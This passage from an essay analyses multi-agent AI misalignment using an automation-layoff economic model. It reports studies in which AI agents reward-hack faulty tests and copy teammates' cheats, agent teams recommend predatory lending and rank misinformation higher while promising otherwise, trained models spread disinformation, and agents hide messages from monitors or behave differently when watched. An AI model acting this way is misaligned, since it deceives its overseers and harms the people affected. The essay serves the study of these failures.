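Even this narrower term overlaps with older ones. The demand externality in the layoff model explains why firms automate too much and can be used to calculate the tax that would stop them. Calling the market misaligned adds nothing to that calculation.

Pinter's AI agents are an example of what economists call an agency problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to an agent who may have other goals or know things the principal does not. LaCroix uses this framework to explain AI misalignment and identifies three sources: the AI system may have the wrong objective, its owner may be unable to see or verify what it is doing, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. The framework usefully connects AI to a long line of research on managers, employees and elected officials. It fits the layoffs less well, because owners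 can lose money through what other owners do even when every AI system has the right objective, serves its owner and does nothing its owner cannot see and verify.

The case for a new word is stronger when an institution loses its reasons to serve people. A government that neglects its citizens because it needs them less has not broken a contract, and the neglect is not a side effect of a trade between other people. Political scientists have the term "rentier state", but it describes only governments. Kulveit and colleagues' broader term also covers companies and markets, so we can ask what keeps each of them responsive to people and whether that would survive if AI did the work.

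Whether institutions can be misaligned can affect how we judge an automation tax. In the worked example with twenty firms, suppose the government takes a quarter of workers' income in tax and has no other revenue. Before AI arrives, all its revenue comes from workers. With an automation tax that holds firms to the cooperative optimum, about 38 percent comes from automated tasks. The tax corrects the externality, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy can leave people more dependent on the state just as the state comes to need them less. *Position* has the same difficulty, since it warns against governments that depend on AI revenue while proposing a new source of it. A legislature could reduce the danger by paying the automation revenue directly to displaced workers, so that the government's own budget still depended on people who work. The displaced workers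 would then depend on later legislatures to continue the payments.

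## Whether well-aligned AI agents add up to a well-behaved group

In the layoff model, twenty AI systems can each serve their owner faithfully and still leave all twenty owners worse off than if every firm had held back. Companies now use groups of AI agents to write software and plan business strategy, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents behave worse together than alone. But a group can behave badly because of its members' situation or because of faults they already had. The layoff model is a good place to start because we can assume its agents have no faults.

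### A perfect adviser for every firm

Suppose each of the twenty firms in the worked example asks an AI adviser what share of its tasks to automate. The adviser is built only to maximize its owner's profit and never makes a mistake. It recommends 68 percent, the same share the firm would have chosen without it. Every owner gets the best possible advice but gains only 0.006 per unit of labour, whereas each would have gained 0.061 if all the firms had shown restraint.

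An adviser could also give some weight to other firms. Let θ (theta) be the value it puts on each dollar that rivals lose, from 0 (it ignores the loss) to 1 (it counts the loss like its owner's). It then recommends

α = (s − ℓ/N − θℓ(1 − 1/N))/k,

which in the example is 0.6825 − 0.3325θ.

| Weight on rivals' losses (θ) | Recommended automation | Cost to a firm that does this alone | Gain to its 19 rivals together | Each firm's profit if all do it |
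|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| **0.1** | 65% | 0.0006 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| **0.5** | 52% | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| **1** | 35% | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.061 |

A firm whose adviser counts rivals' losses in full gives up 0.055 while its rivals gain twice as much, so its owner has good reason to look for another adviser. The firm gives up much less if its adviser has only a slight concern for its rivals. At θ = 0.1, the rivals gain twenty times what the firm gives up, because the last tasks a firm automates are barely profitable for it but hurt its rivals as much as the first ones. If every adviser had this slight concern, profits would almost triple.

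However, an adviser that did this without telling its owner would no longer be doing what the owner wants. The formula also includes only rival firms' losses. An adviser that gave equal weight to workers' lost income (0.7 per task) would recommend no automation. Aligning each AI system with its user therefore doesn't remove the harm, and aligning it with everyone requires deciding whose losses count.

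### Promises that depend on other promises

As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, no voluntary agreement among the firms would be self-enforcing. But AI agents might be able to make promises that managers cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

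The twenty firms' agents could use the same idea. Each would commit its firm to 35 percent automation if all the others made the same commitment, and to 68 percent if any did not. A firm risks nothing by signing, because if another firm refuses, everyone earns 0.006 as before. If all the others have signed, signing raises the firm's profit to 0.061.

The contract is fragile because every firm has to sign. If each firm has a 5 percent chance of failing to do so, perhaps because its agent malfunctions, all twenty sign only 36 percent of the time. With a hundred firms, the chance is 0.6 percent. A contract that needs fewer signatures is less fragile but gives each firm a reason to stay out and let others sign. Eleven is the smallest number of firms for which the pledge pays. If exactly eleven sign, each of them earns 0.009, while the nine outsiders earn 0.070 each, more than they would if everyone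 held back.

*CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark of how well such arrangements work with language models. It covers six models, four social dilemmas and four families of mechanisms. The mechanisms include reputation, where agents play repeatedly with changing partners, and mediation, where players can let a third party decide for them. A mediator for the twenty firms could choose 35 percent if they all delegated the decision and 68 percent otherwise. The firms would then have to trust only the mediator and would not need to read one another's code.

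Either arrangement fails if an owner can overrule or replace the agent after the others have committed. If it works, it creates a different risk, because software that can bind twenty firms to automate less could also be used to make them charge higher prices.

### Agents that follow the majority

Real AI agents have faults, so for each experiment we have to ask how much of the result those faults explain. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 copies of the same language model. Each copy supported one of two opinions. At every step, the researchers picked a copy at random, showed it which opinions the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose one. The copies had no memory and were shown no arguments. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, some political and some as trivial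 as cats versus dogs.

When 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B started out evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on "gender self-identification". When 45 of the 50 started out favoring "biological sex classification", the whole group ended up agreeing on it in almost every run. On energy, the copies always settled on renewables, however many started out supporting fossil fuels.

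One formula fits nearly all the results. The probability that a copy picks the opinion it is inclined towards is

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where m is that opinion's lead in the group (from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does), β measures how strongly the copy conforms, and h measures its own inclination. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

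Suppose that β is 2 and that only 10 percent of the group support the opinion the copies are inclined towards. If h is 0.2, a copy picks that opinion 8 percent of the time when asked. This is less than 10 percent, so support shrinks further and the group gets stuck. If h is 0.3, the copy picks it 12 percent of the time, so support grows until it takes over. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. For an OpenAI model, about 30 percent did.

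De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a safe group. But "aligned" here means only that a model holds to its usual opinion, and a shift from preferring cats to supporting dogs does not seem dangerous. The formula also describes how one agent responds to a majority, so a tester could find the weakness by showing a single agent an invented list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate a lone model in this way. The group gets stuck because its members conform, and tests miss this trait if they never show an agent what others think.

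### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, which the company trains to follow a published constitution. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations based on American enforcement cases, and AI graders scored the proposals against principles from the constitution. The other two were to write software.

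In one case, a bank wants to earn more from lending, and its most profitable customers are poorer households that keep refinancing. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. A team of agents using the same model recommended focusing on areas where households earn less than $45,000, and keeping records to defend the policy to regulators. Across the business tasks, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues sometimes stopped emailing them.

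Single agents refused more often than teams, but refusals account for only about 22 percent of the difference in ethics scores on these tasks. Human raters also scored the teams' proposals lower, without knowing which proposals came from teams.

One software task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. In one run, an agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while a teammate wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for a single agent.

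Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far below single agents the teams scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Business advice** | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| **Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis** | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| **Recommending news** | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Each row compares different agents working together in the same way. In the first two rows, the newer model nearly closes the gap, so much of the trouble came from the older model's tendency to go along with other agents. The news task is better evidence that dividing up work can itself cause harm. Even there, part of the harm seems to come from poor teamwork, since an agent that had read both the documentation and the code could have spotted the contradiction.

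Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and agents running on GPT-5 mini often failed to format their emails correctly.

### Cheating that spreads

Cheating can spread between agents much as opinions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

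Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

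The group's behavior also depends on the individual agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated even without a teammate's example. When the instructions to lone agents said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such instruction. A teammate's accepted cheat therefore seems to work partly as permission, which an agent can also get from a careless instruction.

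These results do not show which company's models are safest, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

### Competition that changes the agents

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. Another language model played twenty simulated people who chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the two models on the messages they preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but after training, one of them advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

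After training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, a relative increase of 188.6 percent. Llama's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, while disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons between models before and after training. Even small percentages can matter when a company sends millions of messages.

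The trained models mislead people more often even when they work alone, so the experiment does not show good agents adding up to a bad group. It supports the worry that firms competing for customers will train or choose worse agents. That worry resembles Alchian's argument about firms, that the market rewards whatever wins, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Separating the agents from their situation

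Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups, so developers have to establish it again at each level. Großmann's evidence includes four studies, two of which are the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. In one of the other two, changing the order in which agents interacted altered the group's decisions, even though the models and instructions stayed the same. But Großmann concedes that none of the four studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Vaid's experiments and El and Zou's don't show this either.

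Researchers could build a better test from the layoff model by having twenty AI agents each run a firm in a simulated market. They would give the agents the figures from the worked example and tell each one to maximise its own firm's profit. The agents would choose how much to automate only once, so none could punish another later. An agent that followed its instructions would automate 68 percent of its firm's tasks whatever its rivals did.

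The researchers would then plant five agents that announce they will automate 90 percent. Following them would cost an owner 0.024 per unit of labour, so any agent that moved towards 90 percent would be at fault. If the other fifteen stayed at 68 percent, their situation would explain any profit they still lost compared with what they would earn if every agent held back. To check this, the researchers could keep the same agents and change the rules so that displaced workers recover all their income. The harm should then disappear.

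Business advice is harder to test because no formula gives the right answer. Researchers could save everything an agent had seen before each step and ask its users whether they would have approved that step. If they approved every step but rejected the final result, the fault would lie in how the steps combined. The users would have to state what they wanted before seeing the result because, as Großmann warns, people can call almost any harmful outcome unintended afterwards.

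### Rules and penalties around the agents

Pierucci and colleagues propose a remedy for both causes, called Institutional AI. It would govern agents while they work instead of relying on training alone. Its core is a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how officials record and review evidence. Monitors would reward or penalise agents so that following the rules became their best choice, whatever goals they had.

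Pierucci and colleagues argue that training alone is not enough, because agents can learn goals that their developers never chose. They cite an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

An owner could introduce such rules within one firm without anyone else's help, such as a rule that agents can't drop a colleague who has raised an ethical concern until someone has answered it. But no owner has a reason to penalise its own agent for rivals' losses. Some authority over all twenty firms would have to impose a penalty of 0.3325 per automated task, which would amount to the automation tax.

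Großmann's criticisms of monitoring are directed at AI safety in general, but they also apply to this proposal. Monitors become less reliable when agents know that someone is watching, and agents can hide messages to one another in innocent-looking text. An authority can partly make up for missed violations with larger penalties. If it caught one in four, it would have to charge 1.33 per task instead of 0.3325. But that is almost twice what a firm saves by automating the task, so a false accusation would be expensive. An agent with a hidden goal might also accept the penalty and carry on.

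Oversight has had mixed results in experiments. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviews alone did not close the gap between teams and single agents. Pierucci and colleagues could reply that reviewers need the power to punish, and enforced rules did work better than a written ban in their group's market experiment. But when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell only from 96 to 68 percent. The line did not threaten the agents who read it with a penalty, so a direct threat might work better.

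The penalty would also depend on who writes the rules. The twenty firms would set it at 0.3325, which maximizes their profits. Workers would still lose about a quarter of their income at that level, so they would want a higher penalty.
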